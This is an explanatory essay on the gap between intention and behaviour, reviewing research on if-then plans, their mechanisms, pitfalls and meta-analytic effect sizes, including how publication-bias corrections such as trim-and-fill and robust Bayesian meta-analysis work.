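# If-then plans, precommitment and checklists as remedies for the gap between intention and behavior

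## Why people fail to do what they intend, and three kinds of remedy

A woman decides to check her breasts for lumps some time in the coming month. The check is free and takes a few minutes, but the month ends and she has not done it. *Implementation intentions*, by Prestwich, Sheeran and colleagues, reports that in a 1997 study by Orbell and colleagues, 70% of the people who had this intention and did not carry it out said they had forgotten.

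The intention–behavior gap is psychologists' term for the difference between what people intend to do and what they actually do. Most research on it concerns health, especially exercise, diet, contraception and cancer screening, but the gap also occurs when people intend to save energy or look for a new job. Researchers in this field define an intention as an instruction people give themselves, and measure it with simple questionnaire items such as "I intend to do X".

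A goal intention names only the outcome or act a person wants, in the form "I intend to reach Z". Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, use the term only for outcomes and call a resolution to perform a particular act a behavioral intention. Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer (2021), in *If-then planning*, use it more broadly, counting both "I want to lose 10 pounds" and "I want to eat more fruit" as goal intentions. The broader sense is more useful because neither statement specifies when the person has to act.

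People have tried three kinds of remedy for the gap between intention and behavior. An if-then plan, or implementation intention, links a specific situation to a specific response, such as "If I go looking for a snack, then I will start with an apple." A precommitment device removes a later option in advance or makes it less attractive. Reminders and checklists remind people of their intention just before they act. Which remedy is worth trying depends on how the person would otherwise fail to carry out the intention.

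### How large the gap is

Researchers measure the gap in two ways, which *Beyond the cross‐section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025) compares. One is to ask many people how strongly they intend to do something, record later what they did, and calculate how much of the variation in behavior their intentions predict. The gap is the variation left unpredicted. The other is to calculate what share of the people who intended to act did not.

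Intentions seem to predict behavior well when the relationship is measured by correlation. In 2002 Sheeran pooled ten meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies), covering 422 studies and 82,107 people. The correlation between intention and later behavior averaged 0.53, which is a large effect by the conventions of psychology. Intentions accounted for 28% of the variance in behavior (0.53 squared).

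Intentions look less effective when we count the people who act on them. In studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening, Sheeran found that a median of 47% of the people who intended to act did not. Only 7% of those who didn't intend to act did so. The gap between intention and behavior therefore consists almost entirely of people who meant to act and didn't.

These results are compatible. Among 100 people who intend to act and 100 who do not, Sheeran's rates imply that 53 of the intenders and 7 of the others will act. The correlation between intending and acting among these 200 people is 0.50, close to his average, even though an intender has only a 53% chance of acting. Much of the correlation's strength comes from the 93 people who neither intended nor acted. The percentage of intenders who act is therefore a better guide than the correlation to how likely people are to carry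 out a sincere intention.

Later estimates of the correlation between intention and behavior are lower, but estimates of the share of people who fail to act on their intentions are about the same. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change*, report an average correlation of 0.42 across 465 studies. For exercise alone, Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, found a correlation of 0.41 across 92 studies with 47,548 participants, or about 17% of the variance. Rhodes and de Bruijn (2013), in *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?*, found that 46% of people who intended to be physically active failed to follow through. Researchers repeated the analysis in 2023 with 25 samples and 29,600 people and found that 47.6% failed. In *From Intention to Enactment*, a 2026 study of Chinese undergraduates, more than a third of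 those who intended to exercise regularly did not report doing so at follow-up. That gap is smaller, but the students reported their own exercise, and people tend to overstate how much they do.

All of these numbers describe groups, so we can't infer from them whether a given person exercises more in the weeks when she intends to exercise more. Jekauc and colleagues argue that the field has too often drawn conclusions about individuals from group data. They cite work by Conroy and colleagues in which about half the variance in intentions to be active, and over three quarters of the variance in daily activity, was within individuals rather than between them. The intention someone reports on Monday may have changed by Thursday.

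### From correlation to cause

A correlation can also arise when the intention doesn't cause the behavior. Someone who already runs three times a week will say that she intends to run next week, and she will run, both because of habit. When researchers control for past behavior, the correlation in Conner and Norman's summary falls from 0.42 to 0.22. Hagger (2025), in *Psychological Determinants of Health Behavior*, complains that researchers in this area often describe correlational findings in causal terms.

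Studies can also understate the link between intention and behavior. For example, Jekauc and colleagues point out that a study may ask about a vague intention ("exercise regularly over the next six months") but then record the minutes of activity in a single week. Controlling for past behavior may also overcorrect, because researchers tend to measure past and future behavior with the same questions, which artificially strengthens the correlation between them. Conner and Norman raise this point about attitudes, and it seems to apply equally to intentions.

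Researchers can avoid this problem by running an experiment. They randomly assign people to a treatment that strengthens the intention or to a control group, then compare what the two groups do. They usually report the result as an effect size *d*, the difference between the two group averages divided by the groups' common standard deviation.

An effect size *d* can be converted into the chance that a randomly chosen treated person scores higher than a randomly chosen control. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, the treated person's score minus the control's averages *d* standard deviations. The standard deviation of this difference is √2 times that of either group, because both people's scores vary. The chance that the treated person scores higher is therefore Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. This chance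 is 50% at *d* = 0, and 56%, 64% and 71% at the customary benchmarks for small, medium and large effects (0.20, 0.50 and 0.80). Even with a large effect, the control scores higher in about 29% of such pairs.

*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) reviewed 47 experiments that strengthened people's intentions and then measured their behavior. The treatments changed intentions by *d* = 0.66 and behavior by *d* = 0.36. A treated person therefore had a 68% chance of intending more strongly than a control, and a 60% chance of doing better on the measured behavior.

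Prestwich and colleagues conclude from this that intentions control behavior less than the correlational studies had suggested. That may be right, but these two numbers are weak evidence for it. If a correlation of 0.53 were entirely causal, raising intentions by 0.66 standard deviations should change behavior by 0.53 × 0.66, or 0.35 standard deviations, which is almost exactly what the experiments found. The experiments do show that even a treatment that strengthens intentions considerably changes behavior only modestly.

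The 0.36 figure may overstate the effect of intentions, because treatments that strengthen an intention can also affect behavior by other routes. Conner and Norman describe intentions as carrying the effect "at least partially". Rhodes and Dickau, who pooled experiments on physical activity alone in 2012, found a change in behavior of only *d* = 0.15. McDermott (2016) identified techniques that raised people's intentions about activity and diet but found that those techniques had no effect on behavior, though the review was small and ended with a call for larger ones. More persuasion therefore seems unlikely to help much when people already intend to act.

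### Reading the trials

A 95% confidence interval helps readers judge whether a remedy works. It is a range around an estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. Its width depends mostly on the number of people in the study. A trial with 100 people in each group and an observed *d* of 0.36 has an interval from about 0.08 to 0.64. With 25 in each group, the interval runs from about −0.20 to 0.92, which is compatible with both no effect and a huge one.

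Publication bias is the distortion that arises when journals and authors publish positive results more often than null ones. The distortion is greatest among small trials. With 25 people per group, the confidence interval excludes zero only if *d* is at least roughly 0.57. If the true effect is 0.36 and only trials whose intervals exclude zero are published, every published trial of that size exaggerates the effect, and so does their average. Much of the older literature on changing behavior consists of small trials, so a pooled effect is less trustworthy than its narrow confidence interval suggests.

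The estimated effect of a remedy also depends on who counts as treated. Suppose a clinic sends 1,000 people a letter asking them to write down when they will come for a check-up, and sends another 1,000 a plain letter. Only 400 people in the first group write anything down, and attendance in that whole group is 2 percentage points higher than in the second. The intention-to-treat effect is 2 points, because it compares everyone in the two groups, whatever they did with the letter. The effect on those reached, the 400 who wrote something down, is 2 divided by 0.4, or 5 points, provided that the letter did nothing for the other 600. The 2-point figure is useful to a clinic deciding whether to send the letter, and the 5-point figure to a psychologist asking whether writing down a time helps people. Comparing the 400 with the 600 would mislead both, since people who write down a time are probably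 more likely to attend anyway.

### How intentions fail, and what answers each failure

Forgetting is the simplest failure and perhaps the most underrated. The 70% in Orbell's study may be too high, because it is more comfortable to tell a researcher "I forgot" than "I couldn't be bothered". Laboratory evidence is harder to dismiss. Sheeran and Webb cite an experiment by Einstein and colleagues in which 8% of young, healthy participants failed to do something they had intended after a delay of five seconds. When the experimenters divided their attention, 24% failed. The obvious remedy is a reminder that arrives when the person can act on it. An if-then plan is a kind of reminder, with the situation itself as the prompt.

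People can also remember an intention and still miss the chance to act on it. Sheeran and Webb think this is most likely when opportunities are brief or rare, when there is a deadline, or when someone could reach the goal in several ways and has not chosen one. Prestwich and colleagues describe the problem as an intention that the person has not worked out in enough detail. Someone who intends to lose weight has to decide, at each meal and in each free hour, whether to act and how. A plan settles these questions in advance. It also helps with the preparation that many goals require. For example, people who firmly intend to use a condom often have not bought one.

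People can also be drawn off course after they have started. Other goals compete (45% of the people who failed to exercise as intended in one study said they were too busy), old habits take over, and worry gets in the way. People are also reluctant to check their progress, and Sheeran and Webb note that few regularly check their bank balance or keep track of what they eat. An if-then plan can help people decide in advance how to respond to a particular distraction. The other remedy is to check progress regularly. Harkin and colleagues pooled 138 interventions that got people to monitor themselves, and found a change in behavior of *d* = 0.40. The interventions had increased monitoring by *d* = 1.98, so it took a large increase in monitoring to produce that change in behavior.

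Changing one's mind under temptation is a different problem, because the person no longer holds the original intention when it is time to act. People who make a resolution when they are calm or well fed underestimate how much they will want to break it when they are upset or hungry, and they are good at finding reasons why today is an exception. An if-then plan is a weak defense here. Bieleke and colleagues describe an experiment by Legrand and colleagues in which participants gave up a planned response once it began to cost them money, even if they had made an if-then plan. A precommitment device does not depend on the person still wanting what she wanted last week, so it is the natural remedy for present bias, the pull of rewards that are available now. Its drawback is that it binds just as tightly when the change of mind is sensible.

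This research hardly covers the last kind of failure, in which people do not see that the moment calls for their intention. A man who sincerely intends to be honest sometimes rounds up the mileage on an expense claim without it occurring to him that honesty is involved. He has not forgotten his intention, and nothing has tempted him to abandon it. He could not report the lapse in a questionnaire either, because he does not know it happened. A reminder or checklist item that he sees as he fills in the form might help, because it does not depend on him noticing that honesty is at stake. An if-then plan could do the same only if its if-part named something he can hardly miss, such as the signature line. A plan that began "If I face a moral question" would not help, because he does not recognize that he is facing one.

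Real cases combine these failures, and people also commonly fail to act for a separate reason, which is that they lack control over the behavior. Webb and Sheeran's experiments showed that intentions have less effect in such cases. A woman with no transport to a screening clinic needs a lift rather than a plan, a penalty or a reminder.

Reminders, checks and binding limits are also used in the design of AI systems that act with some independence. A language-model agent is a language model, the kind of program behind modern chatbots, that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. Each tool call requests a single action, such as deleting a file or sending an email. The context, which is the text the model works from at each step, consists of its instructions, the exchange so far and the results of earlier tool calls. A safety rule given at the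 start of a task may be many pages back in the context by the time the agent requests the one tool call to which the rule applies. Only experiments on agents can show whether they then have a similar gap between intention and behavior.

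## How an if-then plan turns a cue into an action

In the 1997 study of breast self-examination, Orbell and colleagues asked some of the women to decide when and where they would examine themselves. This plan set a time and a place but gave the women no new reason to do the examination. Of the women who made the plan, 64% examined themselves, compared with 14% of those who did not make one. In *Goal Implementation*, Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer cite the result as evidence that plans help people remember to act.

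### Where the idea came from

In the early twentieth century two German psychologists, Narziss Ach and Kurt Lewin, disagreed about what an intention is. Ach thought it was a mental association between a future situation and a response, so that meeting the situation brings up the response much as a question brings up a memorized answer. Lewin thought it was a "quasi-need", something like hunger, which pushes a person to act until she has satisfied it. According to Bieleke and colleagues, neither side won the argument, though both refined their positions and collected evidence.

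Peter Gollwitzer returned to the dispute between Ach and Lewin in a 1993 paper and proposed separating goal intentions from implementation intentions. The strength of a goal intention matters roughly as Lewin supposed, while an implementation intention works through association, which was Ach's view.

Gollwitzer and Heinz Heckhausen had already worked out where planning belongs in the pursuit of a goal. Their 1987 Rubicon model has four phases, in which a person weighs her wishes against each other, plans how to pursue the one she has chosen, acts, and then compares the result with what she wanted. The model is named after the river Julius Caesar crossed to start a civil war, because once she has committed herself to a goal, she can only succeed or fail at it. Achtziger and Gollwitzer (2018), in *Motivation and volition in the course of action*, consider the clear boundaries between phases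 the model's major innovation, because people think differently on either side of them. Before choosing a goal, people consider the pros and cons evenly, but afterwards they concentrate on the means and pay less attention to whether the goal is worth having.

If-then plans belong to the second phase, so they can only help with a goal the person already has. In a 2005 study by Sheeran and colleagues, planning helped students who firmly intended to study but made no difference to those whose intention was weak.

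By 1999 Gollwitzer was calling the effect of an if-then plan "strategic automaticity". The person makes one deliberate decision, and the action later starts more or less by itself. Habits also start by themselves, but they take many repetitions to form. The theory claims that a single mental act can produce the same automatic start.

### One plan, step by step

Suppose a woman wants to examine her breasts every month. She first chooses a cue, which can be an opportunity to act or an obstacle she expects to meet. Her cue is stepping out of the shower on the first Sunday of the month. Then she chooses a response, which should be something she knows how to do and can begin immediately.

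Next she joins the two in a sentence: "If I step out of the shower on the first Sunday of the month, then I will examine my breasts." Experimenters usually ask people to write the sentence down, often several times, and to picture themselves carrying out the plan. The if-then form itself seems to matter. Bieleke and colleagues describe a study in which Chapman and colleagues asked 557 young adults to plan to eat more fruit and vegetables. Those told to use the if-then form increased their intake by 66% more than those free to word their plans as they liked.

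Three weeks later the Sunday arrives, and she is thinking about something else. According to the theory, naming the cue in a plan has made it more active in her memory, so she is more likely to notice it. Noticing it should then bring the response to mind through the link she made, so that she starts without having to decide again. Only starting is supposed to become automatic; the examination itself still takes care and attention.

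### Evidence for the two processes

Aarts and colleagues tested the first process in 1999 with students who had to redeem a coupon on a routine walk through a cafeteria. Half made an if-then plan, and before the walk all the students did a task in which they decided as fast as possible whether strings of letters were real words. The planners recognized words related to their cue faster, and more of them redeemed the coupon. Their faster recognition statistically accounted for the difference in redemption. Other experiments found that cue words disturbed planners' concentration even when the words were played into the ear the planners were trying to ignore.

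The second process should make responses fast and nearly effortless, with no need for a new decision. Brandstätter and colleagues had people press a button whenever a number appeared, while also doing another task. Some had planned to respond especially fast to the number 3, and they did so whether the other task was easy or hard. Bayer and colleagues flashed the cue too briefly to be consciously seen. People who had made a plan about triangles then classified angular shapes faster, but people with only a goal did not.

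Webb and Sheeran tested both processes together in 2007, as Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer describe. Participants had to find a made-up word, "avenda", in a word-search puzzle. One group familiarized themselves with the word, and the other planned to respond to it quickly. Before the puzzle, Webb and Sheeran measured how readily each person recognized the word and how strongly it brought the planned response to mind. Each measure independently explained part of the planners' advantage. Webb and Sheeran assigned the plans at random but only measured the two processes without manipulating them, so the people who rehearsed the plan most carefully may have scored higher on both measures and on the puzzle for some other reason.

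The automatic part also depends on the goal, so it is less like a reflex than it may sound. When Seehausen and colleagues told participants that they no longer had to reach their goal, the plan stopped affecting their memory for the cue.

### Three experiments from 1997

*Implementation Intentions and Effective Goal Pursuit* (Gollwitzer and Brandstatter, 1997) reported three studies that are the best-known early tests of whether plans change behavior. In the first, 111 female students in Munich each named two projects they meant to finish over the Christmas break, an easy one, such as writing a letter to a friend, and a difficult one, such as writing a term paper. The researchers asked whether the students had already committed themselves to when, where and how they would start. After the break, the students had finished 62% of the difficult projects that had a plan and 22% of those that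 had none. For easy projects the figures were 84% and 78%, which did not differ reliably.

The students decided for themselves which projects to plan, so they may have planned the ones they cared about most. They rated their planned projects as more important and closer to completion than the others. Controlling for such ratings one at a time reduced the correlation between planning and finishing a difficult project only from 0.38 to between 0.32 and 0.34. This small drop suggests that these differences don't explain most of the correlation, but a student's rating of a project's importance on a ten-point scale is a crude measure of how much she wants to finish it.

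The second study solved this problem by assigning plans at random. The researchers asked 86 students to write a report on how they had spent Christmas Eve within two days of it and post it back. Half of them also chose when and where they would write it. The headline result, that 71% of the planners and 32% of the others wrote the report on time, covers only the 36 students whose reports the researchers could match to a group (12 of 17 planners and 6 of 19 others). More than half of the students sent nothing back. If each group began with 43 students, the intention-to-treat comparison is 28% against 14%. The planners' rate is still twice as high, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 31 percentage points.

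Other details of the second study support the theory better than its main result does. Of the 12 planners who wrote on time, 10 did so on the day they had chosen. The planners seem to have been more punctual than the others but no more eager, since they sent back no more reports and wrote shorter ones (183 words on average, against 258).

In Gollwitzer and Brandstatter's third study, 60 male students watched a video of a man making hostile remarks about foreigners and marked the moments that seemed best for answering him. Some also committed themselves to speaking up at those moments. When they watched the video again, both groups could stop the tape and argue back. Those who had committed themselves spoke an average of 4.8 seconds from their marked moments, compared with 6.0 seconds for the others. The difference is small, but the researchers reasonably respond that the chance to make a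 point in an argument can pass in 1.2 seconds.

The plan's effect on the quality of the arguments depended on the students' interest in the subject. Judges rated the planners' arguments as more convincing among students with a strong interest (2.8 against 2.3 on a four-point scale), but less convincing among those with less interest (2.4 against 2.7). Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer later wrote that the planners' speed did not lower the quality of their arguments, which is true only on average.

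### Plans to ignore, to stop and to think

The then-part of a plan can name a mental response, such as ignoring the cue, as well as an action. Schweiger Gallo and colleagues gave people with a spider phobia the plan "If I see a spider, then I will ignore it." Their fear of spider pictures fell to the level of people without the phobia, whereas merely intending not to be frightened did not help. In a further study, brain recordings showed a weaker visual response within about 120 milliseconds of the picture appearing, while deliberate attempts to suppress a reaction usually take at least 300 milliseconds.

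If-then plans can also help people hold back an action. De Pretto, Rochat and Spierer (2017), in *Spatiotemporal brain dynamics supporting the immediate automatization of inhibitory control*, asked people to press a button as fast as possible whenever a letter appeared, except when it was a particular letter or had a particular color. One group was given the exception as an ordinary instruction, "In that case, you have to withhold your response", and the other was given it in if-then form. In the early blocks, the if-then group wrongly pressed on 15.8% of the trials where they should have held back, compared with 23.1% for the other group.

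The experiment was small, with 32 people in the analysis. The effect was *d* = 0.82, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 1.5. The if-then group also tended to respond more slowly to the other letters (358 milliseconds against 337), and they were not reliably better at telling the two kinds of letter apart. They had mainly become more reluctant to press, so their restraint came partly from general caution. That is still useful when a wrong press does more harm than a slow one.

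When people can't know in advance whether they should act or stop, they can plan to think instead. Henderson and colleagues tested this in 2007 with students who had chosen a strategy for answering knowledge questions. Some planned to switch strategies if they received disappointing feedback, while others planned to think about how their strategy had been going. Students who had planned to switch did so after a bad summary score even if their recent answers had been improving, whereas those who had planned to think were less willing to switch when their results were improving.

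An if-then plan can specify a point of view to adopt. Wieber and colleagues had students in groups of three play city councillors who were funding a new kindergarten as news about the project got steadily worse. Groups with only a goal kept up their spending, but groups that had planned to judge the project as neutral observers who weren't responsible for earlier decisions reduced it.

### Planning to deliberate

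Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Planning to deliberate thoroughly*, took this further with a plan that did not specify what to think about or how: "If the situation looks unfavorable, then I will deliberate thoroughly!" The planned response is in effect a check the person makes before going on. They tested the plan on escalation of commitment, people's tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action because they have already invested in it.

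In Study 1, 83 people played an executive with 10 million euros to invest in one of two company divisions. They then saw figures showing that their chosen division had done well or badly over five years, and split another 8 million euros between the two. All of them had the goal of making good decisions, and half also had the plan, which they pictured and wrote down three times. If the plan made people pay attention to the results, it should have reduced investment in the chosen division mainly when that division had done badly.

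Planners put somewhat less into their original division overall (*d* = 0.37, *p* = 0.098), but there was no sign that this depended on the news (*p* = 0.57 for the interaction). Planners who got bad news did differ significantly from the other three groups combined, but Doerflinger and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison cannot establish that the news made the difference. They conclude that planners were less attached to their first choice whether the news was good or bad. They suggest that the good news was ambiguous because the division people had passed over was losing money.

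Study 2 replaced the invented company with poker for real money. Each of 63 students played 40 rounds against a computer whose cards they could see. Players started each round with 310 points, and revealing the five shared cards one at a time used up 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 points. A player who saw all five and won got 620 points, and one who lost got nothing. A player who opted out earlier kept the remaining points. The researchers could calculate the chance of losing at every step, so they knew whether each new card was good or bad news for the player.

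If the situation looked unfavorable, half of the students planned to deliberate and the others planned to "decide quickly and spontaneously". Both plans named the same cue, so any difference had to come from the response. The deliberators' bets followed the chance of losing more closely. In the researchers' statistical model, each rise of 10 percentage points in that chance cut the odds of betting again by about 37% for deliberators and about 28% for spontaneous players. The deliberators also took longer to decide, mainly when they were likely to lose, which suggests that the cue triggered the deliberation.

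Comparing a plan to deliberate with a plan to be spontaneous may exaggerate the benefit of deliberation, because the plan to be spontaneous may have made people careless. Study 3 therefore added a group with only the goal of making money, for a total of 102 university and high-school students. It also changed the cue from an unfavorable situation to "If a new card is revealed", which a player can recognize without making a judgment. A 10-point rise in the chance of losing cut the odds of another bet by about 29% for deliberators, 26% for people with no plan, and 25% for spontaneous players. The difference between the two plans was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and the difference between deliberators and people with no plan was even smaller. Deliberators thought for 3.37 seconds on average, compared with 3.15 for people with no plan and 2.79 for spontaneous players.

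Following the odds more closely is also not quite the same as playing well. Before the last card, a player has 160 points left and can keep them or stake them on winning 620. If we ignore draws, staking them yields more points on average whenever the chance of winning exceeds 160/620, or about 26%. A player with a 70% chance of losing should therefore still bet.

The studies also did not compare the plan with a simple instruction to deliberate, so the if-then form may have contributed little. They provide fair evidence that people can build a pause for thought into a plan and that the pause will happen roughly when they intended. It is much less clear how much this improves their decisions, since it added only a fifth of a second of thought.

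### When a plan gets in the way

An if-then plan directs attention to its cue, which can make people miss other opportunities to act. Parks-Stamm and colleagues had 56 students listen to a story and respond to every five-letter word. All of them knew that "mouse" and "Laura" would come up, and half made if-then plans for those two words. The planners caught more of the two words (21.4 on average, against 19.7) but fewer of the other five-letter words (10.6 against 12.4). Their total was almost the same as the other group's (32.0 against 32.1), so the plan shifted the students' attention without improving their overall performance.

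The loss is worse when the planned cue never appears. Masicampo and Baumeister asked 102 students to find out Bill Murray's birth year while visiting various websites. Some planned to look it up when they reached the film database IMDb. These students did better than the others if they reached IMDb, but worse if Wikipedia was the only site that could help.

Some people notice a chance to act but pass it up because they feel bound by their plan. In an experiment by Häfner, a staged computer crash gave participants time to fill in a questionnaire they were supposed to complete later. Only 34% of those who had planned when to fill it in used the break, compared with 57% of those who had only a goal. The difference disappeared once Häfner excluded participants who thought the experimenter would not want them to fill it in then. People following their own plans have no experimenter to please,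 so they may pass up fewer chances outside the laboratory.

Plans carry over to situations that resemble the cue. In a driving simulator, Brewster and colleagues found that drivers sped less if they had planned for being stuck in stationary traffic and then got stuck behind a slow vehicle. Plans for very different situations, such as traffic lights turning red, did not help. Plans can also cause errors when a situation resembles the cue but calls for a different response. In *More than planned* (Bieleke et al., 2018), participants sorted geometric figures, and some had planned a fast response to one of them. Compared with people who had only a goal, the planners were quicker with that figure (624 milliseconds against 721) but less accurate with similar figures that needed a different key (90.5% correct against 94.3%). An earlier experiment by Webb and Sheeran found no such errors, so the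 problem probably depends on how alike the situations are and how much people hurry.

People can also keep following a plan after it stops being useful. Jaudas and colleagues gave people the goal of finding the shortest way through mazes and told them that a green arrow would mark shortcuts. Some planned to press a button quickly whenever the arrow appeared. The arrow turned out to be right only 30% of the time, and the planners were slower than the others to stop following it. When the experimenters told them they were failing, the planners stopped following it as readily as the others.

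This stubbornness looks like habit, and van Timmeren and de Wit (2023), in *Instant habits versus flexible tenacity*, tested whether plans create habits instantly. Young adults learned which responses to pictures earned which outcomes. Some used plans about the picture ("if I see stimulus X, then I will respond") and others used goals about the outcome ("for outcome Z, I will respond"). The researchers then changed the value of some outcomes, so some pictures now required a different response. A habit links a picture to a response regardless of the outcome. If plans had created habits, planners should have done worse than those using goals where the value had changed and better where it had not.

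Planning helped people learn the responses at first, but in the later test the planners did worse overall, whether or not the value had changed. The difference was clearest in the second of the two experiments. A habit would not produce this pattern. Van Timmeren and de Wit think the planners had attended to pictures and responses and so learned less about which outcome each picture signaled. They advise caution with if-then plans when people do not yet know how their actions lead to results. That seems right, and it also fits the maze experiment, where people planned around a signal before finding out whether it worked.

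Other experiments show people using plans flexibly. Achtziger gave participants a plan not to judge soccer fans negatively and told them it applied only when they heard a tone, and the plan affected their reactions only then. In the card experiments by Legrand and colleagues, people gave up a planned response once it cost them money. Planners chose the critical card 72% of the time in the first quarter and 31% in the last, while people with only a goal went from 60% to 39%. When the penalty was only having to press the space bar repeatedly, planners kept choosing the card (74% at first and 77% at the end), while the others chose it less often (73% and then 63%). People seem to abandon a plan when the penalty is obvious or someone points out that the plan is failing, but more slowly when they have to notice for themselves.

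### Several plans, and plans that say "not"

Bieleke and colleagues warn that making several plans to avoid missing opportunities can make each plan less effective. They cite Verhoeven and colleagues on planning for several cues to unhealthy snacking, and Vinkers and colleagues on adding a "Plan B". A likely reason is that a plan works by giving one link between a cue and an action priority over others, and several plans for the same goal compete for that priority.

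Making several plans does not always hurt, though. Achtziger and colleagues had competitive tennis players make four plans each on the day before a match, choosing from lists of obstacles and responses. These players received higher ratings for performance and fitness, from themselves, their coaches and their teammates, than players who had only a goal or neither a goal nor plans. The four plans dealt with separate problems rather than offering alternative solutions to the same one. However, the ratings were subjective, and the players knew they had made plans. People can also make one plan with a broad cue. Epton and Armitage found that office workers who planned for one general obstacle ("If I'm tempted not to be physically active") reported increasing their activity as much as those who planned for several specific ones.

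Plans whose then-part only rules something out can backfire. The person has to name what she wants to avoid, and the plan may tie it more closely to the cue. Bieleke and Wolff had 62 female students hold two interlinked rings for as long as possible without letting them touch. Those who had planned to ignore the strain and tell themselves to keep going held out no longer than the others. They also reported more exertion, 9.4 compared with 8.2 on a scale where 10 was the maximum and 11 meant beyond it. One explanation comes from Daniel Wegner's theory of ironic processes, in which people trying to keep a thought out of mind have to keep checking for it, and the checking brings it back.

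The plan to ignore spiders and the if-then instruction not to press a button both worked, so negative plans do not always fail. Someone told not to press a button only has to do nothing for half a second. But someone who plans not to eat chocolate when she is sad still has to do something with the next half hour, and she is used to eating chocolate. Replacing the habit seems more promising. Holland and colleagues had office workers plan to recycle things they had been throwing away, and the workers were still recycling two months later. By contrast, Verplanken and Faes found that planning healthy meals added a behavior without changing the old habit, since people ate more healthy food but no less unhealthy food.

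### Rewriting a weak plan

A customer-service manager who is ashamed of some of the emails she sends might plan, "If I get annoyed, then I will not send a rude email."

The first problem is the cue, which requires her to judge that she is annoyed when she probably thinks she is only being frank. "Unfavorable" in the first poker study had a similar weakness. A newly revealed card was a better cue because nobody could dispute that it had appeared. She also needs an event as her cue, so the plan becomes "If I finish typing a reply to a complaint, then I will not send a rude email."

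The response still names only the rudeness she should avoid and gives her nothing to do. "Then I will be polite" would be little better, because she can't start being polite in the way she can start reading. "Then I will read the complaint again before I press Send" gives her a definite act. It also leaves her free to decide what to do next, whereas a plan to soften every reply would serve her badly when a complaint deserves a firm answer.

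She should then check which situations the cue misses. If her worst emails go to colleagues, a plan about complaints will never apply to them, and it may make her less alert to those emails. Broadening the cue is probably safer than adding a second plan, so she writes, "If I finish typing a reply to someone who has criticized our work, then I will read their message again before I press Send." She writes it out three times and pictures herself following it at her own desk. Because people are slow to notice that a plan is failing, she counts for two weeks how often the second reading makes her change the reply. If the count stays at zero and the rude emails continue, she needs a different response.

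## How large the effect of if-then plans is

Many of the experiments that found large effects of if-then plans were small, so an average over many experiments is a better guide to how much plans help. *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants and found an average effect of *d* = 0.65, much larger than later estimates. An effect of that size means that a person with a plan has about a 68% chance of doing better than a person without one.

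### How the estimate fell

The average test in the 2006 review had only about 85 participants, so publication bias could easily have inflated the result.

Gollwitzer and Sheeran checked for publication bias by comparing published with unpublished studies. The average effects were almost the same, 0.65 and 0.67, according to the guide *Implementation Intentions* by Yu-kai Chou, a product design consultant. This similarity does not rule out bias, because reviewers can include only the unpublished studies they hear about, and researchers may be quicker to mention the ones that worked. A researcher who measures several outcomes and writes up only the best one also inflates the result, whether or not the study is published.

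Keller, Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2020), in *Changing behavior using the model of action phases*, pooled existing meta-analyses. Their combined estimate was 0.54, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.51 to 0.57, and the individual meta-analyses ranged from 0.24 to 0.99. The narrow interval is misleading because meta-analyses on neighboring topics often include the same trials, so they are not independent evidence. Any publication bias in the original trials also carries over into the combined estimate.

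The largest review so far, *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025; first published online in 2024), covers 642 tests and reports average effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the type of outcome. Two secondary accounts, Chou's guide and an entry also called *Implementation Intentions* on the website The Behavioral Scientist, both put the average across all 642 tests at 0.36 and the average for behavior at 0.27. Chou adds that the behavioral figure comes from 301 tests.

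The other tests measured what people thought or felt, such as how quickly they noticed a cue or how much a picture frightened them. Plans affect these outcomes more, as one might expect. In a laboratory, the experimenter makes sure the cue appears, usually within minutes, and participants have little else to do when it does. But someone who plans to go running after work on Tuesday may have to stay late, or get home to find a sick child.

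### Two corrections for publication bias

Sheeran and colleagues found strong evidence of publication bias and, according to the two secondary accounts, corrected for it in two ways. Trim-and-fill barely changed the overall average, from 0.36 to 0.35, but robust Bayesian meta-analysis cut it to 0.15 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.22). Whether plans have a respectable effect or a very small one depends largely on which correction is more accurate.

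Trim-and-fill starts from a funnel plot, a graph with one dot for each study. A dot's horizontal position shows the effect the study found, and its height shows the study's precision. Large studies cluster near the top, close to the average, while small studies scatter widely at the bottom, so the dots form an upside-down funnel. If small studies with disappointing results are not published, the bottom left of the funnel will be empty.

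The analyst estimates how many dots on the right of the funnel have no counterpart on the left. She removes those dots, recalculates the center from the rest, and repeats both steps until the number of unmatched dots stops changing. She then puts the dots back and, for each one, adds an invented dot at the same distance on the other side of the center. If the center is 0.30, a study that found 0.90 gets an invented counterpart at −0.30. The corrected estimate is the average of all the dots, real and invented.

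This works well if the missing studies are the ones with the lowest effects, but journals and authors tend to select results by statistical significance, which depends on both the size of the effect and the size of the study. For example, if the true effect were 0.15 in every study, and only positive results whose confidence intervals exclude zero were published, about 7% of trials with 25 people per group would be published, and their average effect would be 0.69. About 32% of trials with 200 people per group would be published, and their average effect would be 0.26.

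In this literature, trim-and-fill could lower the estimate toward that of the larger trials, but not much below 0.26. The larger trials have also been subject to selective publication, which the method cannot detect.

Robust Bayesian meta-analysis, which Maier, Bartoš and Wagenmakers developed, includes publication bias in the calculation. It uses a set of statistical models that cover every combination of whether there is an effect, whether it varies between studies, and whether publication bias has distorted the results. Models with an effect and models without one start out equally probable. The analyst then calculates how well each model predicts the results and adjusts its probability to match. The final estimate is the average over all the models, weighted by these new probabilities. For example, if a model that puts the effect at 0.10 ended up with a probability of 60%, and one that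 puts it at 0.22 with 40%, the estimate would be about 0.15.

One of the two kinds of model that account for publication bias is the selection model, in which a study's chance of being published depends on its *p* value. Many results just past the threshold of significance, and few just short of it, suggest that many null results are missing. If null results seem to be published only a fifth as often as positive ones, the model in effect gives each published null result five times the weight of a positive one.

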